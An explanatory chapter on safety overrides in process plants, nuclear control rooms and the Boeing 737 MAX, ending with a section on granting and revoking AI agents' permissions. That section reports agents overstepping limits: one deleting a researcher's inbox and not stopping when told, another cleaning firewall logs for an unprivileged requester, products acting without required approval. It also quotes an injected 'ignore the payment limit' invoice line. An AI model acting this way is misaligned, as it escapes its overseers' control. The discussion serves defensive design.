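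Oil refineries and chemical plants have far more varied equipment than reactors, and many of their safety functions have only one or two sensors. Their main standard, IEC 61511 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, relies more on procedure than nuclear practice does. Engineers in these plants usually say "override" for what nuclear engineers call a bypass.

Suppose a level transmitter closes the feed valve when a tank is nearly full, and the transmitter needs replacing while the plant runs. The plant may keep running with the function bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures reduce the risk enough. For example, an operator might watch a second level gauge and be ready to close the feed valve by hand. That gauge must not take its reading from the transmitter being replaced. After the analysis, an authorized person approves the override, and the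 plant sets a maximum time for it. Staff log the override, the control room displays it, and a key or password limits who can apply it.

The standard also requires a written procedure for clearing the override. In this case, the technician would check the new transmitter against the second gauge before putting it into service, because a transmitter that reads too low would leave the tank unprotected after the log entry was closed.

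Designers disagree about what should happen when the time runs out. A timer can restore the function automatically, without anyone having to remember. But if a technician still has a transmitter disconnected, the logic may treat the missing signal as a dangerous level and shut down the plant, and restarting it can be hazardous. Many plants instead use the timer to sound an alarm, and someone must then either lift the override or get approval for more time. This avoids the needless shutdown, but extensions are easy to grant, so an override meant for one shift can last for weeks. Automatic restoration is better where it is safe. Expiring credentials apply the same idea to AI agents.

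Start-up overrides are closer to the nuclear operating bypass. A pump may have a trip that stops it when flow is low, to prevent overheating. Flow is zero before the pump starts, so the trip would keep it from starting. A start-up override can suspend the trip until flow rises above the trip limit or a set time, such as 30 seconds, has passed, whichever comes first. Without the time limit, a pump that never established flow would run unprotected until it failed.

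### Shelving an alarm

An alarm alerts an operator to a condition but does not act on it, so suppressing the alarm restricts what the operator learns. ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, set out how operators may suppress alarms. Shelving an alarm removes it from the active display for a limited time, after which the software restores it. If a sticking level switch sets off an alarm every ten seconds, or 360 times an hour, shelving that alarm lets the operator see the others.

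The standards treat two other cases separately from shelving. Logic may suppress a low-flow alarm whenever the pump is off, which is the alarm equivalent of an operating bypass. Maintenance staff may also take an alarm out of service under a written procedure, and it stays out until someone restores it. Shelving is quicker than that procedure, so it needs tighter limits. Plants decide in advance which alarms operators may shelve and for how long, and they keep a visible list of shelved alarms so that the next shift knows what is missing from the display.

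Shelving the high-level alarm on a tank does not affect the trip that closes its feed valve. But if technicians have bypassed the trip and the compensating measure is an operator responding to the alarm, shelving the alarm removes the tank's remaining protection. Each decision may look reasonable to the person who makes it, so someone has to compare the override log with the list of shelved alarms, preferably before approving either restriction.

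### How much protection a bypass costs

The cost of a bypass is easy to underestimate, because good safety functions fail so rarely that even a short absence matters. Suppose a function fails on demand with probability *p*, and staff bypass it for a fraction *f* of the year with nothing in its place. It fails with probability *p* for the rest of the year and with certainty during the bypass. If a demand is equally likely at any hour, the overall probability of failure is

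*(1 − f)p + f*

If *p* = 0.005, or one failure in 200 demands, eight hours of bypass in a year of 8,760 hours gives *f* = 0.0009 and a total of about 0.0059. A hundred hours gives *f* = 0.0114 and a total of about 0.016, more than three times *p*.

IEC 61511 groups safety functions into safety integrity levels. For functions that act only on demand, level 2 covers average failure probabilities from 0.001 up to 0.01, and level 1 covers those from 0.01 up to 0.1. The function starts the year comfortably within level 2 but crosses into the level 1 range after about 44 hours of restriction in the year. At 100 hours its performance is therefore in the level 1 range, although every part of it works as well as before.

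With a compensating measure that fails with probability *c*, the total becomes

*(1 − f)p + fc*

Planners commonly assume that an operator with a clear reading, a simple action and enough time might fail once in ten attempts. A tired operator with other work to do might fail half the time.

| Bypass in the year | No compensating measure | Measure fails 1 time in 10 | Measure fails 1 time in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
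| 8 hours | 0.0059 | 0.0051 | 0.0055 |
| 100 hours | 0.016 | 0.0061 | 0.011 |

Only the better measure still keeps the function in the level 2 range at 100 hours. Naming a person in the "compensating measure" box of a permit therefore gives little assurance unless someone has estimated how well that person can do the job.

An annual average can also make a bypass look safer than it is while it lasts. During an uncompensated bypass, failure on demand is 200 times as likely as usual. Demands are also spread unevenly over the year, since many accidents happen during start-up, when temperatures and flows are changing and staff are most likely to want an override. If a demand is ten times as likely during the bypassed hours as at other times, eight hours of bypass raise the overall probability of failure on demand to about 0.014, which is already in the range for safety integrity level 1. A hundred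 hours raise it to about 0.11, which is too high for any level.

### Bayer CropScience, 2008

On the night of 28 August 2008, a vessel exploded at the Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers. Staff had been restarting the unit that made methomyl, an insecticide, after a long shutdown in which the company replaced the vessel and installed a new computer control system. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, published its findings in January 2011.

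The vessel, called the residue treater, decomposed leftover methomyl in hot solvent. Staff were supposed to fill it with clean solvent and heat it to a minimum temperature before adding any residue. At that temperature methomyl decomposes as it arrives, so little builds up. In a cold vessel it accumulates, and when the contents get hot enough, a large amount decomposes at once and releases more heat and gas than the vessel can vent.

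An interlock prevented staff from feeding residue into the vessel until the vessel was ready. They overrode the interlock and started the feed without filling the vessel with solvent or heating it as required. Pressure later rose unexpectedly, and two operators went to check the vent. By then the reaction was out of control, and the vessel burst. A tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people at Bhopal in India in 1984, stood about 80 feet (24 metres) away. A blast mat shielded the tank, and it did not leak.

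The board identified the deliberate override as a principal cause. It traced the practice to a heater that could not reliably bring the vessel up to temperature, which staff had worked around in earlier start-ups. The board also found that the company, under pressure to resume production, had begun the restart before staff had finished the safety review, the equipment checks and the calibration of the new computer system, and before operators were fully trained on that system.

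The override lacked the conditions needed to make it effectively temporary. Staff could apply it without solvent in the vessel, and it did not end when residue began to accumulate. An operator could have compensated for the missing interlock by sampling the contents and stopping the feed if the methomyl concentration rose, but the override did not require this check.

Restoring the interlock automatically once the vessel reached its minimum temperature would have protected very little. A cold vessel full of unreacted methomyl passes that temperature as it heats toward a runaway, so the interlock would have returned when the vessel was already warm enough to satisfy it, and would have allowed the feed to continue. A useful limit would have had to track the danger directly, for instance by stopping the feed after a small fixed quantity until a sample showed that the methomyl was breaking down.

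A time limit could also have helped, if it was short enough to stop the feed before a dangerous amount had accumulated. But the heater was too weak, and unless it was fixed, staff would probably have asked for another override at the next start-up.

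## What the operator must see and how much time there is

An override helps only if it takes effect before the harm occurs, and the operators at Bayer CropScience responded too late. Operators have to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide what to do and do it, and the equipment then needs time to respond:

*detection + diagnosis + decision + action + system delay < time until harm*

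Suppose a tank will overflow 10 minutes after its high-level alarm sounds. The operator notices the alarm after 1 minute, spends 4 minutes comparing two gauges, takes 1 minute to decide and 2 minutes to reach the valve control, and the feed valve needs 90 seconds to close. The total is 9.5 minutes, which leaves 30 seconds to spare. But if these are typical times, an operator who is slightly slower than usual will be too late. Planners should use slow times instead of average ones. They can also increase the margin by setting the alarm to sound at a lower level or fitting a faster valve.

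### The thirty-minute rule

Reactor designers allow for the limited time operators have by automating the plant's first response to a fault. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says safety functions should start automatically for any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes. Operators should not have to do anything during that time, so water tanks, for example, must be large enough to last without anyone refilling or switching them.

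The guide divides the sequence into points that the plant's owner has to estimate or calculate. The times below are invented for illustration.

| Point in the sequence | Minutes after the indication |
|---|---|
| The plant needs the safety function | −1 |
| The control room shows that it is needed | 0 |
| Operators have a diagnosis and a plan | 18 |
| Designers may first count on a manual action | 30 |
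| Operators finish the action | 38 |
| Latest time at which the function must start | 55 |
| The plant is in a safe state | 75 |

Operators here have 12 spare minutes if the diagnosis takes longer than expected, and another 17 before the deadline. If the diagnosis took 40 minutes, designers could not count on any action before then, and the margin before the deadline would shrink from 17 minutes to 7. If the function had to start by minute 35, the plan would fail, and the designers would have to automate the start or give the plant more capacity.

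The reason for the 30-minute rule is that people make the most mistakes just after an event begins, when many alarms sound and they do not yet understand the situation. At Three Mile Island, the operator cut back the injection less than five minutes into the accident. ONR says the 30-minute figure was not derived from measurements of how long operators need, because that time depends on the event and the plant.

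Lackman and Söderlund (2013), in *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed*, trace the general approach to that accident and to Chernobyl, after which designers automated more and gave operators fewer ways to stop safety functions. Timing rules are older. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) had draft criteria for operator actions in the 1970s, and its *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set minimum times before a safety analysis could count on an operator to act. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how plants calculate, validate and track these times.

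Regulators differ on when the half hour begins. European reactor regulators count from the event that starts the accident, while ONR counts from the moment the control room shows that the safety function is needed. The IAEA suggests 60 minutes for work outside the control room, because someone has to travel to the equipment. ONR accepts that a crane driver may need far less than 30 minutes, since the driver is already at the controls and the right response to every fault is to stop.

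The rule applies to accidents that designers have planned for, and it assumes that the automation works. On 25 July 2006, a short circuit outside the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden sent a surge through a reactor's electrical supplies. The reactor began shutting down automatically, but two of its four emergency diesel generators failed to supply power. Some instruments stopped working, and operators could not see whether the control rods had gone in. Staff connected the two generators by hand after 22 minutes. According to Lackman and Söderlund, the investigation concluded that if all four generators had failed and nobody had intervened within eight hours, the core would most likely have melted.

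ONR's guide would have allowed the operators at Forsmark to act when they did. During the half hour, operators may start a safety function early or restore a failed one. They should not be able to stop or weaken a function that is working correctly while the signal for it persists. This restriction is close to the lock that the American bulletins of 1979 avoided, and it has a similar weakness if the function starts to cause harm. The British principles protect only a "correct" safety action, so designers must work out in advance when an action stops being correct.

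### What the interface has to show

More time does little good if the control room gives operators the wrong picture. To decide on an override and check its result, they need to see:

- what the automation is doing now, including which equipment it has started or stopped;
- why it is doing so, such as the measurement and limit that triggered it;
- which bypasses and other restrictions are active, and what they prevent;
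- whether a command took effect, according to a measurement of the equipment itself.

A display should show the command and the measured result separately, so that an operator can see when they disagree. At Three Mile Island, the lamp for the relief valve showed only the electrical signal to the valve, so it went out when the signal stopped, even though the valve was stuck open.

The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, published in December 2025, reviews such failures, though much of the research in it dates from before 2010. It describes an inadvertent safety injection on 29 June 2007 at Unit 2 of North Anna, the plant whose reset button had moved the ventilation dampers in 1979. A failed diode in one of the two trains (duplicate sets of equipment) triggered the injection at 17:52. The operators followed their emergency procedure and started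 both trains by hand a minute later. At 18:00 they tried to reset both, but only one reset. They did not know why, and no procedure covered an injection signal that would not reset.

Staff could not operate some valves from the control room while the order remained, so they had to go to the valves and operate them by hand. A relief valve opened about 50 times, and 2,800 gallons (10,600 litres) of reactor coolant ended up in the containment basement. The next morning, staff removed the fuses from both trains to clear the order. The NRC thinks the operators would have turned to other actions much sooner if a display had shown that the logic had not reset.

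A frozen display is harder to spot than a blank one because the last reading may look normal. At one plant, the main alarm system locked up, and the operators did not notice for more than an hour, until one of them saw that an alarm on a separate printer was missing from the main panel. At a chemical plant, an overloaded computer stopped updating its screens during an upset. The operators kept moving valves while they waited for the readings to change, until some valves were fully open or closed. This made the upset worse and led to an emergency shutdown. A visible clock or counter that advances with each update would show when a display has stopped.

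Late readings cause similar trouble. If an operator raises a pump's speed by 10 per cent and sees no change for 20 seconds, the operator may enter the same command again. Both commands take effect, and the pump runs too fast. The correction is subject to the same delay, so the operator may then slow the pump too much. Operators are less likely to repeat a command if the system immediately shows that it has accepted the first one and how long the response should take.

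Operators also have to tell a failed sensor from a failed process. In an experiment the NRC describes, Reising and Sanderson had 44 students run a simulated pasteurising plant. Each of four groups of 11 used either an ordinary diagram or a graphic display that showed how the measurements related to one another. Some groups had a sensor for every important quantity, while others had fewer sensors and a computer that calculated the missing values from them. Students with the graphic display and all the sensors diagnosed faults best, and those with the same display and fewer sensors did worst. In each of the three groups below the best, fewer than half the diagnoses were correct.

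Displays should mark calculated values, because an operator may otherwise treat them as independent confirmation of sensor readings. Suppose a computer calculates the flow into a tank from its level and outflow. If the level sensor drifts upward, the calculated inflow also rises, and the operator sees two consistent signs that the tank is filling. A separate inflow sensor would reveal the error by showing that the inflow had not changed.

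Trained crews do better than students, but they also miss failures. Two nuclear crews at Norway's Halden simulator ran five scenarios, four of them with missing or false readings. They noticed the bad readings in most scenarios, usually because someone pointed out a suspicious value to the whole crew and they checked it against others. Finding the problem took time, and the bad readings sometimes led crews to the wrong procedure. Any time spent finding a bad reading leaves less time for the override. Two crews are too few to estimate a failure rate.

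### Preventing the wrong override

During the Second World War, pilots of American B-17 bombers sometimes raised the landing gear after touchdown when they meant to raise the flaps. The two switches were alike and close together. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis suggested giving the controls different shapes, a small wheel for the landing gear and a wedge for the flaps, so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. Controls that were easier to tell apart would also have helped the operator at Davis-Besse, who pressed the wrong pair of buttons.

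Layout can also prevent accidental operation. A hinged cover stops a sleeve from catching a switch, and spacing buttons apart makes operators less likely to press the wrong one. Controls on a screen need different protection because a row of pumps may share the same control window. The window should name the selected pump and highlight it on the plant diagram.

A confirmation step gives the operator a chance to catch a mistake, but if the box only reads "Are you sure?", operators soon confirm out of habit, and one who chose the wrong pump will confirm it. A better message would read "Stop injection pump B? Coolant is 12°C below boiling", which gives the operator something to compare with the intended action. Too many confirmations make even a good message less effective, and approval prompts for AI agents have the same problem.

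Confirmation also takes time, so the amount required should depend on how much harm a mistake could do and how urgently the operator may need the control. Taking a few extra seconds to confirm is usually justified when stopping injection, but rarely when starting it.

Prioritizing alarms helps operators detect the important ones. On 24 July 1994, the two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion. That is one every 2.4 seconds, too fast for anyone to diagnose a fault. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the plant had too many alarms and most had high priority, so the important ones did not stand out.

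Plants should set an alarm's priority by the harm that follows if nobody responds and by the time left to respond. EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guide, suggests giving high priority to only about 5 per cent of alarms, medium priority to 15 per cent and low priority to the rest. A condition that requires no action should not have an alarm, and where an operator would have too little time to respond, the plant should automate the response instead of relying on an alarm.

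### How automation affects the person watching it

Operators with a good display and what should be enough time may still be slow to take over because they have not been following the task. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this with a car navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommended choices. People worked at one of five levels of control, from making every decision themselves to leaving everything to the program. The program then failed, and they had to continue alone.

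People who had relied on full automation took longer to decide after it failed than people who had worked manually. They noticed the basic facts about as well but understood less well what those facts meant. Intermediate levels of control reduced the loss. The researchers attributed most of it to a shift from actively working through information to passively receiving it. A display that only adds more facts may therefore do little to help an operator understand the situation.

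*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments. As automation took over more of a task, people performed better and had less work while it functioned properly, but they performed worse when it failed. They also understood the situation less well. The harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions.

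Few of those experiments used professional operators in realistic settings. Jamieson and Skraaning tested professional operators in a full nuclear plant simulator, and *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports that the predicted trade-off did not appear. Wickens and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had used an unsuitable kind of automation and had not measured routine performance. They also found some support for the trade-off in the operators' own ratings. The simulator study is a good reason not to assume that the effect is as large in a control room as in a laboratory, but it is too little evidence that experienced operators are immune to the trade-off.

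Researchers also disagree about which part of the task people should keep. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found that people recovered better from a failure if they had been carrying out actions themselves. In a nuclear simulator experiment that Lackman and Söderlund describe, 20 engineering students understood the situation best when they took part in decisions, even if the computer carried them out. For override, taking part in decisions is probably more useful, since an operator who helped choose an action already knows the reason for it.

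Practice also helps operators take over. The NRC describes crews who lost a computer system that guided them through emergency procedures. They went back to paper, which again took three people instead of one. They managed well, but they had only just begun using the system and still knew the old method. A crew that had used it for ten years might find the change much harder. The IAEA recommends that automation fail gradually where possible, so that operators do not suddenly have to do something they rarely practise.

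### Misuse and disuse

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguish two ways people judge automation badly. Misuse is relying on it too much, for example by failing to check it, which leads people to override it too late or not at all. Disuse is ignoring it or switching it off when it would have helped, which leads to unnecessary overrides.

Parasuraman measured misuse of automation with Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in 1993. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges, and they were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about 33 per cent of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82 per cent when it kept changing. Participants who had nothing else to do caught nearly all of them, so the low detection rates came from dividing attention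 between the gauges and other work. De Winter and Stanton report that drivers responded quickly to obvious events such as a braking car, but often failed to react when their automation failed at low speed.

Disuse often begins with false alarms. Suppose a fault is present in 1 in 1,000 checks, and a detector catches 99 per cent of faults but also sounds in 1 per cent of checks without one. In 100,000 checks it will give 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 11 is real. An operator can therefore reasonably expect an alarm to be false, even though the detector is "99 per cent accurate".

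James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton (1995) gave participants a main task along with alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About 90 per cent of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so those with the least reliable alarms ignored most of them. The rest tended to answer all alarms or none. Training people to take every alarm seriously is unlikely to keep them responding to unreliable ones for long. Designers do better to reduce false alarms, or to show the measurement behind each alarm so that operators can check it in seconds.

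### The Boeing 737 MAX

In an aircraft, the crew can have only a few seconds to respond. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down if the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up and a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. A single command could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds.

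Pilots could interrupt and reverse MCAS's trim commands with an electric switch on the control wheel. Five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS could act again if the sensor reading was still high. A pilot who reversed only 1 degree of each 2.5-degree command would end up another 1.5 degrees out of trim each time. The high-water stop at Fukushima's Unit 2 also returned after each override, which was useful because the water level really was high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a false reading could trigger the same wrong command indefinitely.

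On 29 October 2018, the sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. After take-off from Jakarta, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times and kept the aircraft under control. He then handed the controls to the first officer, whose shorter presses of the switch did not fully reverse MCAS's commands. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The pilots had a more lasting override. Two cutout switches between the seats could disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, after which the pilots could turn the stabiliser with a hand wheel. A different crew had used the switches on the same aircraft the day before, when the same fault appeared, and had landed safely. The next crew did not use them. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the crew also had to deal with a stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings.

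On the previous generation of 737, one of the two switches cut off the autopilot's trim commands and left the pilots' electric trim working. On the MAX, either switch cut off both, so pilots could stop the automation only by also giving up electric trim, their fastest way to undo what it had done.

On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The crew knew about the cutout switches from a bulletin issued after the first accident, and used them within about 40 seconds of the first activation. The next automatic command had no effect. But the stabiliser was already pushing the nose down, and the aircraft was flying so fast that air pressure on the tail made the hand wheel too hard to turn. Flight data indicate that the crew restored electric power about two and a half minutes later. They briefly trimmed the nose up, and five seconds afterwards MCAS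 pushed it down again. The crash killed all 157 people on board.

Indonesia's investigators listed several contributing causes of the first accident. Boeing had relied on a single sensor and made poor assumptions about how pilots would respond. The warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on that aircraft, a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, and the crew had coordinated poorly. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's tests of an unwanted MCAS command left out the other warnings a failed sensor would cause. American and French investigators thought Ethiopia's final report gave too little weight to the second crew's handling of speed and trim.

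A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing kept the design even though, years before the 737 MAX accidents, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

The US Federal Aviation Administration approved a redesign in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. After acting once, it cannot act again until the angle has returned to normal. Its command is also small enough for pilots to overcome by pulling back on the control column alone. If both sensors were wrong in the same way, the pilots might still get one unwanted command, but they could keep flying while they worked out the cause.

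## Granting, narrowing and revoking an AI agent's permissions

An operator can leave an AI agent running and change its permissions, which set what tools it can use, what it can use them on, and for how long. The redesign of the 737 MAX similarly kept MCAS but limited how often and how strongly it could move the tail.

### From request to action

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle its invoices, and the model outputs a request to pay a supplier £480. Several things happen before any payment is made.

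1. At the start of the task, the harness gives the model a list of tools, with a description of each and the inputs it takes.
2. The model outputs text in a set format that names the payment tool, the supplier, the amount and the invoice number.
3. The harness sends this request to a policy check, a separate program that compares it with the operator's rules and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny".
4. If the answer is "allow", the harness attaches a credential and sends the request to the payment service. The model never needs to see the credential.
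5. The payment service checks that the credential is valid and covers this payment, then pays the supplier.
6. The harness gives the model the result as text.

The operator can remove the payment tool from the list, change the rule, or withdraw the credential. Removing the tool avoids pointless requests, but the policy check and the payment service must still reject any request that the model outputs anyway.

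Many harnesses find and call tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a policy check between the agent and the program that provides the tools. Every call must pass through this check, so the check can hold or refuse a call before it runs.

### Allow, ask and deny

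An "allow" rule lets an agent's request through without notifying anyone, an "ask" rule holds it until a person decides, and a "deny" rule refuses it. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* documents a test version of such rules for agents on its software-development platform. Under an "ask" rule, the agent pauses and the user sees the tool's name, a description of the action, and buttons to approve or reject it. A tool under a "deny" rule does not appear in the agent's list of tools.

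Rules can conflict when several people set them. On GitLab, the owner of a group of projects can set a rule for each tool, and a project's maintainer can set a different one for that project. The project's rule takes priority, but it can't be less strict than the group's. If neither exists, the platform's default applies.

| Tool | Group rule | Project rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | none | none | ask (default) |
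| Edit a file | ask | deny | deny |
| Edit a file | ask | allow | ask, because a project cannot loosen a group rule |
| Delete a file | allow | none | allow, although the default is ask |

The last row deserves the most attention because a group owner can loosen the default for every project at once. The documentation contradicts itself about tools with no rule. Its table of defaults lists "ask" for tools that write or delete, but the text says that a tool without a rule at any level runs automatically. It would be safer for an administrator to set those rules explicitly.

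Yan's policy check instead applies the strictest rule when rules conflict. Its rules cover consequences, such as spending money or sending information, and one request can have several. Sending a colleague a paid gift card does both, so if spending is on "allow" and sending is on "ask", the user gets a prompt. A request that no rule covers also produces a prompt, so an "allow" rule lets the agent act without asking only where no stricter rule applies.

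The check also needs a safe response to its own failure. If GitLab's rule service has a persistent error, the agent receives no tools, so the design is fail-closed. Reactor logic that counts a failed sensor as a vote to start injection is also designed to fail safely, but there the safe response is to act. If an agent guards a network, losing its tools could itself be dangerous, so the operator needs another safeguard while they are unavailable.

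### Why the check sits outside the model

An operator could instead write a rule into the model's instructions, such as never to pay more than £500. The model reads that rule along with everything else in the task, including invoices and emails from strangers. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) points out that agents inevitably mix instructions with data. An invoice containing the words "ignore the payment limit" might therefore change what the model requests, but it cannot change a limit that the payment service enforces.

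An agent can fail to follow instructions even when no attacker is involved. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

An outside check that enforces an agent's permissions won't stop a harmful action those permissions allow. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company devices. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it to. Security engineers call a trusted program a "confused deputy" when someone with few rights gets it to use its own on their behalf. The policy check therefore needs to take into account who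 made the request as well as which agent is carrying it out.

The check can also make mistakes if it relies on a model. Yan used one to sort tools by consequence from their names, descriptions and inputs. In simulations with a "never" rule for each type of action, the check missed 14 per cent of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4 per cent of those it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11 per cent but raised the needless interruptions to 7 per cent. Yan concludes that this sorting is too unreliable to be a security boundary by itself. A fixed rule such as "no payment over £500" avoids the sorting problem.

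### Credentials that expire

A credential can carry its own limits. The invoice agent's credential might allow payments only to approved suppliers, up to £500 each, for 15 minutes. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends limiting access to the exact resources, operations and time a job needs, and replacing permanent passwords and keys with credentials that expire when the job is done. For high-impact actions, the agent should receive a credential only when it needs one.

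When an agent's permissions expire, it loses access even if the person supervising it is away or has not noticed a problem. The timer on a plant bypass works similarly, but it restores a safeguard instead of removing an agent's freedom.

Revocation is for ending a permission before then, and it can take longer than the operator expects. The payment service may accept any unexpired credential without asking whether someone has revoked it. It may also remember, or cache, an earlier decision that a credential was valid, and rely on that decision for a while after the credential has expired. Payments already in a queue may go ahead whatever happens to the credential. In the worst case:

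*exposure after revocation = remaining credential lifetime + cache delay + work already queued*

The first two terms are times, so they have to be multiplied by the agent's rate of work to give a number of actions. The figures in the table are for a hypothetical agent that makes 10 payments a minute and has another 20 queued.

| How the payment service checks the credential | Further payments | With 20 queued |
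|---|---|---|
| Only the expiry time, with 15 minutes left | up to 150 | up to 170 |
| The same, with a cached decision that lasts 60 seconds longer | up to 160 | up to 180 |
| Asks every 60 seconds whether anyone has revoked it | about 10 | about 30 |
| Asks before every payment | 0 | up to 20 |

At £500 each, 150 payments total £75,000. Checking every minute cuts that to about £5,000. A cap on total spending, say £2,000 per credential, would limit the loss even if revocation failed completely. The queue also needs its own cancel function.

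The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that a central service authorise each request. In one of its scenarios, an organisation gives a customer-support agent broad access at start-up, and an attacker later takes over a scheduling component that the agent uses. Because the system still relies on the original decision to allow access, the attacker can reach account-management functions. But checking every request delays each action, and if the central service fails, every agent that depends on it has to stop. Many organisations will accept reusing an authorisation decision for 60 seconds when an agent reads documents, but insist on a fresh check for payments.

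Short credential lifetimes help only if the operator can also stop renewal. An agent that works for eight hours with 15-minute credentials needs 32 of them, and its harness will normally request them automatically. To cut off access, the operator has to set the issuing service to refuse the next request, or the agent will have a new credential within minutes.

Agents can also pass access on. If the invoice agent starts a second agent to check bank details and gives it a credential, revoking the first agent's access may leave the second one working. The guidance calls for a separate identity for each agent, an expiry time on anything an agent delegates, and a record of who granted what to whom. The record lets an operator trace each grant and revoke the whole chain. A delegated credential should also expire no later than the one it came from. If several agents share one key, revoking it stops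 them all, so an operator may hesitate when they should revoke it.

Even after an agent's permissions are all revoked, the model keeps running and producing requests, though it can no longer act on them. Stopping the model requires a separate control.

### What users can revoke in practice

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research systems from 2024 to 2026 that let individual users set an agent's permissions. Twelve reduced the work of writing rules, eleven gave the rules a precise formal basis, and twelve enforced them deterministically, but none did all three.

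Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it. Two of those six allowed changes only between sessions, so users could narrow an agent's access while it worked in only four. Another two systems adjusted their rules according to what the user had approved or denied, but gave the user no way to undo the adjustment. The caches, queues and delegated credentials described above suggest that revocation is not easy to add later, though some researchers may have left it out of a prototype because they thought it was.

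In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and its desktop agent Claude Cowork, and OpenAI's ChatGPT, ChatGPT agent mode and Codex. These were generally better at letting users change permissions later, with some serious exceptions. The researchers found no way within the app to revoke Claude Cowork's access to a folder once a user had granted it. A new session started without the access, but reopening an old session restored it.

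The settings did not always work as users would expect. When Claude's email tool was set to "Needs approval", the agent once created a draft without asking, apparently because an automated reviewer had approved it. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works through a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without the approval that ordinary ChatGPT required. Codex had a visible switch for automated review, off by default, but the switch applied to every tool in the session. The researchers could not see the products' code, and the products change quickly, so these details may already be out of date.

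### Which actions need a person

Cyber agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly wrote the *Careful adoption* guidance, which the US National Security Agency announced on 30 April (NSA, 2026). Under the guidance, organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should give an agent little access at first, add more as they learn how it behaves, and take access away after failures. An agent should not be able to change its own privileges.

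Under the guidance, the system's designers or operators must decide which actions need human approval. If the agent decided, it could misjudge a risk and so bypass the person who might have caught the mistake. Examples of actions that need approval include resetting a system, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records. A request to delete logs should wait until someone has reviewed it, because the logs may be the only evidence of what the agent did.

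The agencies also want organisations to rate each action by its likely impact and whether it can be reversed. They recommend keeping earlier versions of a system so that staff can return to one that worked, and prioritising reversibility over efficiency until security practices mature. In August, after an incident involving an AI agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks and have a person review and approve their actions.

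*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, turns such ratings into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk ones go ahead and notify an operator, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. The invoice agent could read invoices freely and notify someone when it corrected an address, but it would need approval before paying. The document also recommends a time limit on each approval request, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the agent follows a safe default, which for a payment is to leave it unpaid.

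The guidance treats approval as an important control. The value of approval depends almost entirely on whether the person giving it actually examines the action, and neither document provides much information about that.

### Rules that users write themselves

Standing rules could spare people many of these decisions. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other 7 went beyond them and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

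The first group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight actions automatically and sent the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approve each action | Automated review | Own standing rules |
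|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

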